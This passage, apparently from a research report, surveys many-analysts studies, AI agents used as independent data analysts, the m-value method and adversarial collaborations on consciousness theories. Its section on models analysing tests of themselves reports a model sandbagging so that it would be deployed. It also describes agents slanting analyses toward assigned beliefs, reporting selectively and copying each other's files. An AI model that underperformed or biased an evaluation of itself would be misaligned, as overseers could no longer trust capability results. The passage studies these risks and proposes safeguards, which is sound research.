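The 8 and the 4 aren't quite on the same scale, because the 8 is the width of the middle half of the estimates and the 4 is a standard deviation. In a bell-shaped distribution the middle half spans about 1.35 standard deviations, so a non-standard error of 8 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.9. If the two sources of error are independent, the combined standard deviation for a single team's estimate is √(4² + 5.9²), or about 7.1. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, or 14.

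| Who analyses what | Sampling error | Analyst error | Combined | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team, 150 tasks | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 | ±14 |
| One team, 600 tasks | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 | ±12 |
| Average of nine teams, 150 tasks | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | ±9 |

Running four times as many tasks hardly helps here, because most of the uncertainty comes from the analyst. Averaging nine teams' results helps much more. But as *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) explains, extra teams add no data, so even infinitely many couldn't reduce the uncertainty below the sampling error. Averaging also doesn't remove a mistake that all the teams share.

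*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that the spread across teams in the finance study "rivaled" the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. If a non-standard error is exactly as large as the standard error, the same arithmetic implies that the margin of error should be about a quarter wider than the one a team would normally report. The reported margin is then too narrow, but it still has some use.

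Researchers tend to underestimate this uncertainty. Menkveld found this among the finance teams, and the brain-imaging project found something similar using prediction markets, where researchers bet on what share of teams would report a significant result for each hypothesis. The average forecast was 69% among outsiders and 60% among people who had analysed the data themselves, but the true average was a little over a quarter. A lab therefore can't reliably estimate the non-standard error just by asking its analyst how differently a colleague might have done the work.

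### Where the differences come from

Much of the spread comes from ordinary technical choices. In the brain-imaging study, teams whose processing left smoother images were more likely to report significant results. Software choice also seemed to matter, but the organisers didn't find this effect consistently when they checked it another way. Some of the spread was error. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams produced brain maps that showed the opposite pattern to most of the others, and four of those teams had used a model that didn't properly separate the response to possible winnings from general activity during the task.

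Teams can also draw different conclusions from similar results. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that teams with very similar brain maps gave different yes-or-no answers. In the immigration study, the share of a team's results that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. A lab that asks its analysts for estimates instead of verdicts would avoid some of this disagreement.

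Breznau and colleagues tried to trace the spread in the teams' estimates to its sources. They catalogued 166 features of the teams and their models, from the choice of survey question to the software, and used the 107 that at least three teams shared to predict the results. The recorded research decisions explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. Researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues attribute the rest to choices so small that researchers often don't notice making them.

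Their own comparison suggests that this is only part of the answer. They also ran a multiverse analysis, which means running every defensible combination of analysis choices and reporting the whole range of results. A computer ran these 2,304 models, so a researcher's unnoticed habits couldn't affect the results, yet 23 known decisions explained only about 16% of the variance. Presumably many choices matter only in combination with others, and a formula that mostly adds up their separate effects will miss that. Breznau and colleagues searched the teams' models for pairs of choices that interact and could not explain any more of the variance, but 71 teams were too few to test more than a handful of pairs at once. So the unexplained variance doesn't necessarily come from unrecorded decisions, and even with a perfect log of every decision, we might not be able to tell why two teams disagree.

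Analysts' expertise made little difference to their results. Silberzahn and colleagues found that expertise, prior beliefs and the peer-rated quality of the analysis did not readily explain the differences in the referee results. Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between analysts' results and their expertise or attitudes to immigration. In the 100-study project, experienced researchers were as likely as others to reach divergent results.

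Some evidence points the other way. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a many-analysts study in epidemiology, mentions a later analysis of the referee data in which the analysts whom their peers trusted most got more similar results. Both findings could be true, because better analysts might cluster more tightly around the same average as everyone else. In finance, too, results varied less among teams whose work was easier to reproduce or got higher ratings. In the epidemiology study, the only two analysts who used one particular kind of statistical model worked at the same institute, so some choices may come from local custom more than from skill.

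The finance teams' estimates moved closer together over several stages of peer review. In the immigration study, teams could revise their models after seeing everyone else's results, but none chose to. The only changes came after the organisers failed to reproduce some results and found coding mistakes or models that didn't match what the team had intended. Opponents in a dispute about an AI model might also get more from checking each other's code than from comparing final answers.

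### Were the questions too vague?

Critics say that many-analysts studies exaggerate the problem by asking vague questions. In *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*, Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argue that some of these studies failed to identify why results varied and so gave an overly pessimistic picture of science. If two teams answer different questions, the difference between their answers is weak evidence of how uncertain either answer is.

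The referee study is their best example. Somebody who asks whether dark-skinned players are "more likely" to get red cards might want a simple comparison of rates, in which case the analyst shouldn't adjust for anything. If they want to know whether referees are biased, the analyst has to adjust for other differences between the players, such as position, because defenders get more red cards. Other teams looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and some tried unusual methods simply to widen the range of findings. A few choices were hard to defend if the question was about bias. For example, adjusting for goals scored is a mistake, because a player who gets sent off has less time to score.

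Auspurg and Brüderl tested their explanation by fixing the question as one about bias and running a multiverse analysis of the same data. For each of age, height, weight and position, they could leave the variable out or include it in one of two forms. They could also include the player's club, his country or neither, and could include or leave out his share of victories. Combining these choices gives 3⁵ × 2, or 486, models.

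| | Median odds ratio | Standard deviation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 29 teams | 1.31 | 0.45 | 69% |
| 486 models of one question | 1.28 | 0.06 | 68% |

The spread of the estimates shrank to less than a seventh of its original size, and every estimate was above 1. This strongly supports the objection, though part of the reduction comes from the method, because two like-minded authors drew up the list of acceptable models. A fairer comparison uses only the ten original teams that had clearly treated the question as one about bias. The standard deviation of their estimates was 0.10, still far below 0.45.

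In the last column, however, the share of analyses that were statistically significant is almost exactly the same for the precise question as for the vague one. The typical estimate was close to the threshold for significance, so small differences still determined whether a result was significant. With a precise question, the analysts agreed on roughly how large the effect was, but they would still have disagreed about whether they had found one.

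Teams can also agree on a wrong answer. The data didn't include each player's minutes on the pitch, and Auspurg and Brüderl showed that a fairly small influence from an unmeasured factor would be enough to make the effect insignificant. They thought better data would probably show no bias.

The objection is weaker against the immigration study. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the teams had at least two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, in areas as different as housing and pensions, so they were testing several hypotheses rather than one. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agree that researchers should specify their hypotheses carefully, but say they wanted to recreate a common situation in which social scientists start with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. That is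 a fair defence of the study as a picture of ordinary research, but it doesn't show that a more precise question would have produced just as much disagreement.

The variance figures are a better answer to Engzell. Breznau and colleagues recorded decisions including the choice of survey question and immigration measure, and all the recorded decisions together explained only 2.6% of the variance. By that measure, treating the hypotheses separately wouldn't have removed much of the spread.

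The brain-imaging hypotheses were more specific, since each named a region and a feature of the task. Teams could still draw a region's boundaries differently or use different rules for significance. The organisers applied one set of boundaries and one rule to every team's maps, but the disagreement was about as large as before, so it must have arisen mostly in earlier processing steps. When they combined all the teams' maps, however, they found significant agreement about which parts of the brain were active, so the underlying results were more consistent than the teams' yes-or-no answers.

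Studies with AI agents as analysts also give mixed results. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents given an exact target quantity still disagreed widely. But *When AI Analysts Disagree* found that fixing a single important choice sharply narrowed the spread for most hypotheses.

It is therefore well worth defining the target quantity precisely. Doing so may remove most of the spread in results when people have been answering different questions, but it can't be relied on to remove the rest.

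### What one team's error bars leave out

When a team reports that a model succeeds on 60% of tasks, plus or minus 8 points, the margin usually covers only the chance involved in which tasks were in the test. It doesn't cover how differently another competent team might have analysed the same logs. In the invented example, the first team's range is 52% to 68%, and adding the analysts' disagreement widens it to 46% to 74%. If the lab has a capability threshold at 50%, the model is above it according to the first range, but the wider range includes the threshold, so the lab can't tell whether the model has crossed it.

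The figures from sociology and finance don't measure how large this missing part is for AI models. It may be smaller, because a capability test is an experiment, and in the 100-study project experiments were more robust than studies that only observed people. The scoring may also leave little to argue about, as when a program checks a list of moves. But one scoring choice can matter much more than sampling error, as it did when Karmakar and Chatterjee changed how they extracted answers from the same replies.

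A lab can start by writing down exactly what it wants to estimate. "How good is the model at fixing bugs?" can be read in several ways, so a more precise version would be "the share of these 150 bugs that the model fixes in one attempt within an hour, counting crashes as failures". The two sides in a dispute could each write such a sentence separately and then compare them, which would take very little effort.

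After that, the lab could give the logs to several analysts who haven't seen each other's work, or run a multiverse analysis of the choices that remain. The multiverse analysis takes less work, but *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* notes that it treats every included analysis as correct. Whoever chooses the analyses to include also decides which ones are defensible. With many independent analysts, that decision no longer belongs to one or a few people, as LMU Munich's *New Publication* points out in summarising Auspurg and Brüderl's argument.

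Opponents could get some of the same benefit by drawing up the list together, with each side free to add any analysis the arbiter considers reasonable. If nearly every combination puts the model on the same side of the threshold, the choice of analyst hardly matters. If the results are split, the two sides can look for the choices that move the result across the threshold and argue about those.

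## Using AI agents as independent analysts

Many-analysts studies are too slow and expensive for most disputes. According to *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), the finance teams' work took about 27 person-years. An AI agent can write the analysis code, run it and report a conclusion in under an hour for a few dollars, so several research groups have tried replacing the analysts with agents.

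Four studies from 2026 did this on a large scale. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* appeared in February. In June, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the immigration data that 73 human teams had analysed. In July, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) used the same data and three other datasets. *When AI Analysts Disagree* followed in November, though Gao and Xiao had already described its main experiment in March. The agents in the last three studies ran in Claude Code or Codex, programs from Anthropic and OpenAI that let a model work with files and run code.

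| Study | Data | Runs | Models | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* | Football referees, METR's trial of AI coding tools, US election surveys | 4,946 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Estimate a specified quantity, with one of five attitudes to the hypothesis |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Immigration and social policy | 120 | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex | Design a test, with a neutral prompt, a stated belief or an order to look for support |
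| Miao and colleagues | Immigration, coffee, social media, gut bacteria | 160 | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | Fit 100 statistical models and report one, with one of two opposing beliefs |
| *When AI Analysts Disagree* | Ten years of trades in a US share fund | 150 agents, three rounds each | 100 on Sonnet 4.6, 50 on Opus 4.6 | Choose a measure for each of six hypotheses and estimate its yearly trend |

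### How the agents disagreed

The November experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The agents tested six hypotheses about how the market for the fund had changed, and they disagreed much more on some than on others. The non-standard error was 0.43 percentage points a year for one measure of trading costs, but 10.69 points for trading volume.

Gao and Xiao report that the choice between measuring volume in dollars and in shares explained 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates of its growth. The 90 agents that used dollars found that volume grew by about 6% a year, while the 60 that counted shares found that it shrank by almost 5%. Both can be right, because the price of a share rose. Estimates within each group were almost identical, but averaging all 150 would have been useless because the two groups measured different quantities.

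The agents then revised their work twice. First each agent received written criticism from two AI reviewers. This led 42% of them to change a measure, but the spread hardly moved. Then they saw the five reports that the reviewers had rated highest, and the spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents using the kinds of measure on which they converged. (Among the human finance teams, feedback over several stages cut the spread by 47%.)

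The agents seem to have copied the top reports without working out which method was better. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. In trial runs where agents weren't isolated, they found and copied each other's files. A lab that wants independent analyses should keep its agents apart until they have all submitted their results.

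### Do agents agree more than people do?

The evidence on using AI agents as independent analysts looks contradictory. *AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the 164 human finance teams, using the same data and instructions. The model used a narrow set of methods, and its estimates varied much less than the humans'. On the more complicated hypotheses, its estimates also centred on different values from theirs.

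Alizadeh and colleagues found no such narrowing. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code fitted 1,058 statistical models in 20 runs and Codex fitted 359, compared with 342 from 20 randomly chosen human teams. None of the agents' statistical models matched a human team's model on all 174 recorded decisions, yet the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers counted. An agent that tries 50 variations on one approach produces many models, but its next run may still take the same approach. Alizadeh and colleagues measured how many decisions two models had in common, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The median was about 0.45 for pairs of models from human teams and for pairs from Claude Code, but 0.70 for pairs from Codex. By this measure, Claude Code's models were about as varied as the human teams', and Codex's were much more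 uniform.

The company that made the model seems to matter too. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first round of their experiment with 35 Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares, and the spread for volume fell from 10.69 points to 1.69. Huang and colleagues used only OpenAI models, so their result may reflect those models more than AI agents in general.

Their set-up may also have narrowed the choices. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from showing the trading data to the model, so it wrote its code from a description of the data. Gao and Xiao suggest that agents with access to the data may choose different methods after exploring it. No study has varied the company and the access to data separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

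Even the Claude agents in the finance experiment used a narrower range of methods than the human teams. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, and none calculated relative changes from one period to the next, as 58% of the human teams had. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have led the agents to fit a trend line.

Less variety can be an improvement. Some human estimates went beyond −100,000% a year, and Menkveld (2026), in a short summary of *AI “Errors”*, points out that the AI estimates had no such extremes. He calls this a "benevolent" error because the AI's departure from human practice removed a bias.

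### Variation within and between models

Runs of a single model can disagree. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested six models at four levels of randomness. They recommend running the same task many times because two agents can reach different conclusions from the same data. In the finance experiment, 100 agents ran one model and 50 ran the other, so the 90 to 60 split on trading volume can't have come entirely from the difference between Sonnet and Opus. At least ten agents must have disagreed with most of the agents running the same model.

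Agents running on different models also tend to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which is how well one price movement predicts the next. All of the Opus agents instead used a variance ratio, which compares price movements over short and long periods. A lab that ran only Opus could have mistaken this tendency of one model for a consensus among analysts.

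*When AI Analysts Disagree* concludes that much of the spread came from differences between models. That is probably true for some of the hypotheses, but the choice of measure explained only 16% of the variance in the estimates of market efficiency. Agents that picked the same measure still calculated it differently. For example, those that kept the sign of the autocorrelation typically got a negative trend, while those that dropped it got a positive one. A lab would need several runs from each of several companies' models to see the variation both between models and between runs of the same model.

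### What happens when an agent has a belief

Miao and colleagues gave some agents a short paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and gave others a paragraph stating the opposite. They told all the agents to "analyze it rigorously" and did not tell any of them to look for a particular result.

On the immigration question, the two groups' estimates differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposing views. The human figure comes from a reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau, which found a link between teams' attitudes and their results. The original human study had found no significant link. Agents with opposing beliefs also diverged on the other three questions.

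Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, so that there was no real relationship to find. The two groups still differed, by 0.008, and their choices alone had produced that gap.

Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models in each and using the earlier results to decide what to try next. The logs show that the two groups' results were nearly the same in the first round and diverged over the next nine. Each agent then picked one of its 100 models to report, which widened the gap further. In one case, two agents found almost the same negative association. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either response could be reasonable, but each agent questioned a result only when it conflicted with its view.

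Reviewers passed most of the reports. GPT-5.4 found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 (86%), and passed the two sides about equally often. Miao and colleagues also gave 40 reports to people with PhD-level training in statistics. Three reviewers read each report, and a majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%). These reviewers agreed with each other only weakly, so a pass isn't a strong endorsement. They also saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99, so even an excellent reviewer couldn't have known that the agent had discarded less convenient results.

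Alizadeh and colleagues seem to have found the opposite using the same immigration data. They gave agents the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and the average estimates barely changed. But they averaged all the models in each run, which would hide any bias in choosing which one to report. They also compared agents that had this belief with agents that had none, whereas Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents also didn't have to work through ten rounds of searching, so they may have had less opportunity to drift.

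An explicit order to choose supportive results had a much larger effect. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs under the neutral prompt and in 18 of 20 with the order, although its estimates changed little. Codex's supportive conclusions rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code mostly reached its supportive conclusions by not saying in advance what would count as support. Twelve of its 20 plans had no explicit rule for this, and at least ten of those runs ended in a supportive verdict.

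The February study also found that a sceptical or optimistic attitude affected agents' conclusions only modestly, while orders to find support had a larger effect. Depending on the dataset, the share of supportive conclusions was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among agents under the strongest such orders than among sceptical agents. The gap was largest for METR's trial of whether AI tools make programmers slower, which is also the dataset most like something a lab would argue about.

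### The agentic bootstrap and the m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value (short for "multiverse value"), which measures how unusual a reported result is compared with the results of other analyses that someone could have run on the same data. A p-value, by contrast, measures how unusual the result would be across repeated samples of data, analyzed the same way, if there were no effect.

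They estimate it with a method they call the agentic bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap repeatedly resamples the data to see how much a result varies, whereas this one resamples the analysis:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data and log every analysis they try, including those they abandon.
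3. A model from another company reviews each analysis and discards those with major errors.
4. The results that remain form a reference distribution.
5. The researchers find where the reported result falls in that distribution and calculate its m-value.

If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis in the distribution, then

m(t₀) = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t₀) and P(T ≥ t₀).

Each P is the share of analyses that satisfy the condition. The doubling allows for unusually high or low results, as in a two-sided p-value.

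Suppose a developer reports that a model succeeds on 72% of tasks. Agents then produce 1,000 defensible analyses of the same logs, and only 15 give 72% or more. The m-value is 2 × 0.015, or 0.03, so the developer's figure is unusually high. If 400 of the analyses had given 72% or more, the m-value would have been 0.8 and the figure not unusual.

For the immigration question, 20 agents for each of three personas produced about 6,000 analyses, and 4,392 passed the review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The range containing the middle 95% of the estimates was about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single analysis, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of analysis.

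Miao and colleagues compared this distribution with 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human analyses had been random draws from it, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% would have had one below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

But people may get unusual results just because they analyse data differently from agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that no agent had tried, and some of these could have ended up in the tails without anyone picking a favourable result. When the researchers rebuilt the distribution with Codex, the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one company's model, but both companies' agents could still differ from people in the same ways.

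A small m-value also doesn't mean the analysis is wrong. If most agents make the same subtle mistake, the few analyses that avoid it will look extreme. The value depends on which personas, models and reviewers produced the distribution, so Miao and colleagues say that anyone who reports an m-value should also report how they produced it.

### Mapping the analyses or searching them

The immigration distribution cost about $100 and took 60 runs of roughly 15 minutes each, or 15 hours if run one after another. For a similar price, a lab could map the defensible analyses of its own test data in a day and check the results against a capability threshold. None of the four studies tried this on the logs of a capability test, though Miao and colleagues suggest applying their method to AI evaluations, including the choice of benchmark and scoring metric.

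Someone who wants a particular answer can use the same agents to search for it. Suppose one in ten defensible analyses puts a model below the threshold at which its release would be delayed. Twenty independent runs would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of producing at least one such analysis, and would cost about $34 at Miao and colleagues' cost of $1.68 per run. The person could then report only that analysis, with clean code and sensible reasons for every choice.

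A reviewer is more likely to notice this with access to the complete logs. The AI auditor in the February study read the full transcript of every run. It rejected 57% of runs by the agents with the strongest orders to find support, compared with 23% of runs with neutral instructions. Those agents searched more blatantly than Miao and colleagues' agents, so the two reviews aren't directly comparable. The auditor's rejections narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it, because many of the slanted analyses were defensible.

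Logs are no use if someone deletes the inconvenient ones. In an adversarial collaboration, the arbiter could run the agents and keep every log, and both sides could agree on the number of runs beforehand. If either side wants more runs, it could pay for them, but the arbiter would report those results too.

### When the analyst is the model under test

A lab's most convenient analyst is its own newest model, which may also be the model it is testing. None of the four studies used a model to analyse tests of itself, but they give some reasons for caution about doing so.

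Models may be lenient towards their own work. In the February study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs, compared with 26% to 48% of the other three models' runs. The study can't show whether this was favouritism or whether Sonnet was the best analyst. Miao and colleagues avoided the problem by having an OpenAI model review Claude's analyses.

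Closely related models may also make the same analytical choices. If they tend to exclude crashed runs, for instance, every copy might raise the estimated success rate in the same way. Agreement among a hundred copies would then not make the estimate more trustworthy.

The most worrying possibility is that the model aims for a particular result, as Muse Spark did when it underperformed so that Meta would deploy it. A model with a similar aim could bias an analysis of its own abilities without falsifying anything. It could choose whichever defensible method made it look least dangerous, much as Miao and colleagues' agents chose methods that suited their assigned beliefs. Even without such an aim, a model might choose methods that suit a firm belief about its abilities left by its training.

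Using another company's model would help, but a lab may not want to send its test logs to a competitor. The workaround Huang and colleagues used for their confidential trading data could solve this. The outside model would see only the instructions and a description of the logs. It would write the code, and the lab would run it on its own computers. The lab would still have to show that it ran the code unchanged.

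A version of the shuffled-data test could check for favouritism. The arbiter would take logs from two models, one of them related to the analyst, and randomly swap the labels so that neither model was really better. Agents from several companies would then compare the two. If one company's agents kept finding that the model related to them did better, the arbiter would have good reason to exclude them. A pass would be weaker evidence, because a model might recognise this test as well.

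### Safeguards that the studies propose

After their experiment with 150 agents, Gao and Xiao concluded that most of the extra runs repeated the same choices. They designed a system that divides the work instead. One agent lists the possible choices, and another decides which are valid and which significance test to use, before anyone has seen a result. A third agent runs the analyses, and a fourth checks its code.

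Gao and Xiao tried this on ten published papers, at a cost of $28 to $96 each. The code reviews caught five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy. When a model from another company repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to trust. The other arose because the second model left out an important choice, which made the paper's conclusion look more robust than in the first assessment. Gao and Xiao therefore recommend combining lists of choices from several models.

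Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) worry in *ForkSCOPE* that any list of analysis choices drawn up in advance will miss some and understate the uncertainty. Their system uses AI to extract the choices from the analysts' code and reports, including choices the reports don't mention, and people then check them. It shows where the analyses differ but hides how each option would change the result. This would suit opponents in a dispute about a model, because they could rule on each option without knowing which side it helps.

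The February study recommends publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data, which would at least reveal any instruction to find support for a hypothesis. To guard against what Claude Code did when given that instruction, the two sides could write the rule for reaching a verdict themselves before the agents start. For example, they might agree that a model counts as above a threshold only if at least 90% of the valid analyses put it there. The agents would then supply only the estimates, and the arbiter would apply the rule.

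## What adversarial collaborations have achieved so far

Hardly anyone has studied whether adversarial collaboration works. The evidence consists of one survey of people who tried it and the results of individual projects. Nobody appears to have compared the method directly with ordinary research or with an exchange of critiques.

### What participants say about it

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 people who had worked on 18 adversarial collaborations. Twenty-nine people from 13 of the projects replied. Most had been adversaries, and three had been arbiters.

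About 34% of the survey's respondents said that at least one side had changed its beliefs by the end, 24% said neither had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, for example that they now knew when each side's intuition holds. Those who reported a change said that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved towards them. Nobody said that the results favoured the opponent, and five people complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. Some of these people were probably judging in their own favour, unless every project ended in a draw or the losers didn't reply.

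Participants were much more positive about the experience. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, although nine of them would want the right opponent or question. Most thought the research was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. It was also harder, mainly because the two sides argued at length over methods. But the most common answer about personal conflict was that there had been none.

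These answers come from a favourable sample. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, although Isch and colleagues knew of one team that had given up on a joint article and published separately. The search probably missed teams that fell apart before publishing anything. The share willing to take part again also depends on the 58 people who didn't reply. It would be 31% of everyone contacted if all 58 refused and 98% if they all agreed.

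The survey is therefore reasonable evidence about what a completed collaboration is like, but it provides almost no evidence about how likely a new one is to be completed, which a lab would want to know before starting.

The arbiters had less reason to favour either side. One who had overseen several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't justified a complete change because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2026) fits this pattern. It examined whether political ideology predicts how people update their beliefs, and found effects so small and inconsistent that it advises against broad claims about a strong link.

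Arbiters could also see what each team would have done without an opponent. According to Isch and colleagues, the teams could have made very different choices on their own and reached confident, contradictory conclusions. If that is common, much of the benefit of adversarial collaboration comes from preventing the two sides from publishing conflicting studies separately.

### A seven-year test of two theories of consciousness

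Researchers still take more than 20 theories of consciousness seriously, and their experiments have done little to reduce the number. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* reports that Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed over 400 experiments and could largely predict from an experiment's design alone which theory it would support.

In March 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the neuroscientist Christof Koch brought together 14 people, including the leading advocates of rival theories of consciousness, to design a fairer test. The resulting project, run by the Cogitate Consortium, compared two theories. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, in a way that its separate parts can't account for. Its supporters expect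 to find this kind of network at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central role.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols. Each picture appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and many were turned to the left or right. Participants watched for two particular targets, such as one face and one object, so the researchers could separate brain activity related to seeing a picture from brain activity related to the task.

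The consortium measured brain activity in three ways because each misses different things. It used magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow, on 120 people; magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields, on 102; and electrodes that were already in the brains of 34 epilepsy patients. Before seeing the results, the two sides agreed on three sets of predictions and on what would count as a failure.

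| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can a program read what the person sees? | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the front | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas revealed the kind of picture, but only the back clearly revealed which way it faced |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture is visible | A burst when the picture appears and another when it goes | The back stayed active, but the front showed only the first burst |
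| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | Front and back, briefly | Neither, on the measure agreed in advance |

The missing second burst was the most serious failure for workspace theory. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed bursts at both the start and the end, although 123 responded when a picture appeared. (A looser analysis found one, with bursts earlier than predicted.) The same method found the double burst in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so it could detect the pattern.

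Integrated information theory passed the test of duration, but the standard was low. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. The agreed rule required the right pattern for only one feature of the picture, so the theory passed even though information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second.

The theory's main failed prediction was sustained synchrony in the early visual areas, but the evidence against it is weaker than it looks. The patients had only 12 electrodes in those areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The Bayes factors from the electrodes favoured no synchrony by between 1.15 and 4.9, and 1.15 is hardly evidence at all. The magnetic recordings gave factors above 3 in the same direction.

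Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They had ranked the predictions by importance but had no formula for combining the results, and they called for one. Corcoran and colleagues propose Bayesian scoring, which could provide it.

### How the two sides reacted

The consortium presented the results in New York in June 2023, on a chart with green and red marks. Integrated information theory got more green marks. Melanie Boly, one of its supporters, said the results corroborated its overall claim and suggested that the position of the electrodes might explain the missing synchrony. Kahneman had warned the project's leaders that adversaries explain away inconvenient results. Dehaene joked about following Kahneman's advice, then suggested that the second burst was missing because participants' minds had wandered before the picture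 disappeared.

Boly's explanation is fairly convincing because so few electrodes were in the right place. Dehaene's is less convincing, because information about the kind of picture also did not reappear in the prefrontal cortex when the pictures belonged to a category that participants were monitoring, and participants should have been paying more attention to those. They could still have lost interest as soon as they saw that a picture wasn't the target, which a further experiment could test.

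Supporters of workspace theory replied at more length in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. They argue that the first burst confirmed an important prediction. They also say the experiment couldn't test the theory's central claims, which are about how conscious and unconscious processing differ, because every picture was clearly visible. That is a limit of the design, but both theories' champions had endorsed the experiment beforehand. The consortium also planned a second experiment, which Dehaene preferred, in which people play a video game and miss some of the pictures that flash behind it.

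The advocates weren't entirely separate from the data either. Ferrante and colleagues say that neutral teams did all the research, but ARC-COGITATE's web page about the article, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, lists Boly as a principal investigator at one of the sites that recorded from electrodes. A losing side could complain about this, even though it doesn't mean that anyone biased the data.

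### The public quarrel

The worst conflict came from people outside the collaboration. Hakwan Lau, who favours a third theory, had attended the 2018 workshop, but the group left that theory for another project because they couldn't find predictions that would distinguish it from Dehaene's. According to The New York Times (2025), Lau later reviewed the article for *Nature* and wrote that it was hard to argue that the project "really tests the theories in a meaningful way".

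In September 2023, Lau and others published an open letter with 124 signatories that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. News coverage describing it as a leading theory had helped provoke them, according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. They wrote, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, that the label should apply until the whole theory was testable, not just "hand-picked auxiliary components" that many other theories share.

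Tononi's side answered that the letter had "much fervor and little fact". Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues went further in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, describing the accusation as a sign of crisis in the dominant approach to the mind. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) tried to draw some positive lessons from the dispute in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*.

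Whether or not "pseudoscience" was a fair word, the critics reasonably objected to the experiment because several theories locate consciousness at the back of the brain, so activity there supports all of them. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* makes a similar point from the consortium's own discussion and concludes that the measurements were a bigger problem than the theories. Ferrante and colleagues accept that other theories share some of the predictions, but point out that a failed prediction then counts against every theory that shares it.

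The consortium published its protocol before it announced the results and later released its data, so other people can use both. The data include the recordings described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out further tests of the two theories in monkeys and mice. But Lau told The New York Times that the results didn't seem to have "done anything to the theories", and neither Tononi nor Dehaene has given up his theory.

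### A smaller dispute that moved both sides

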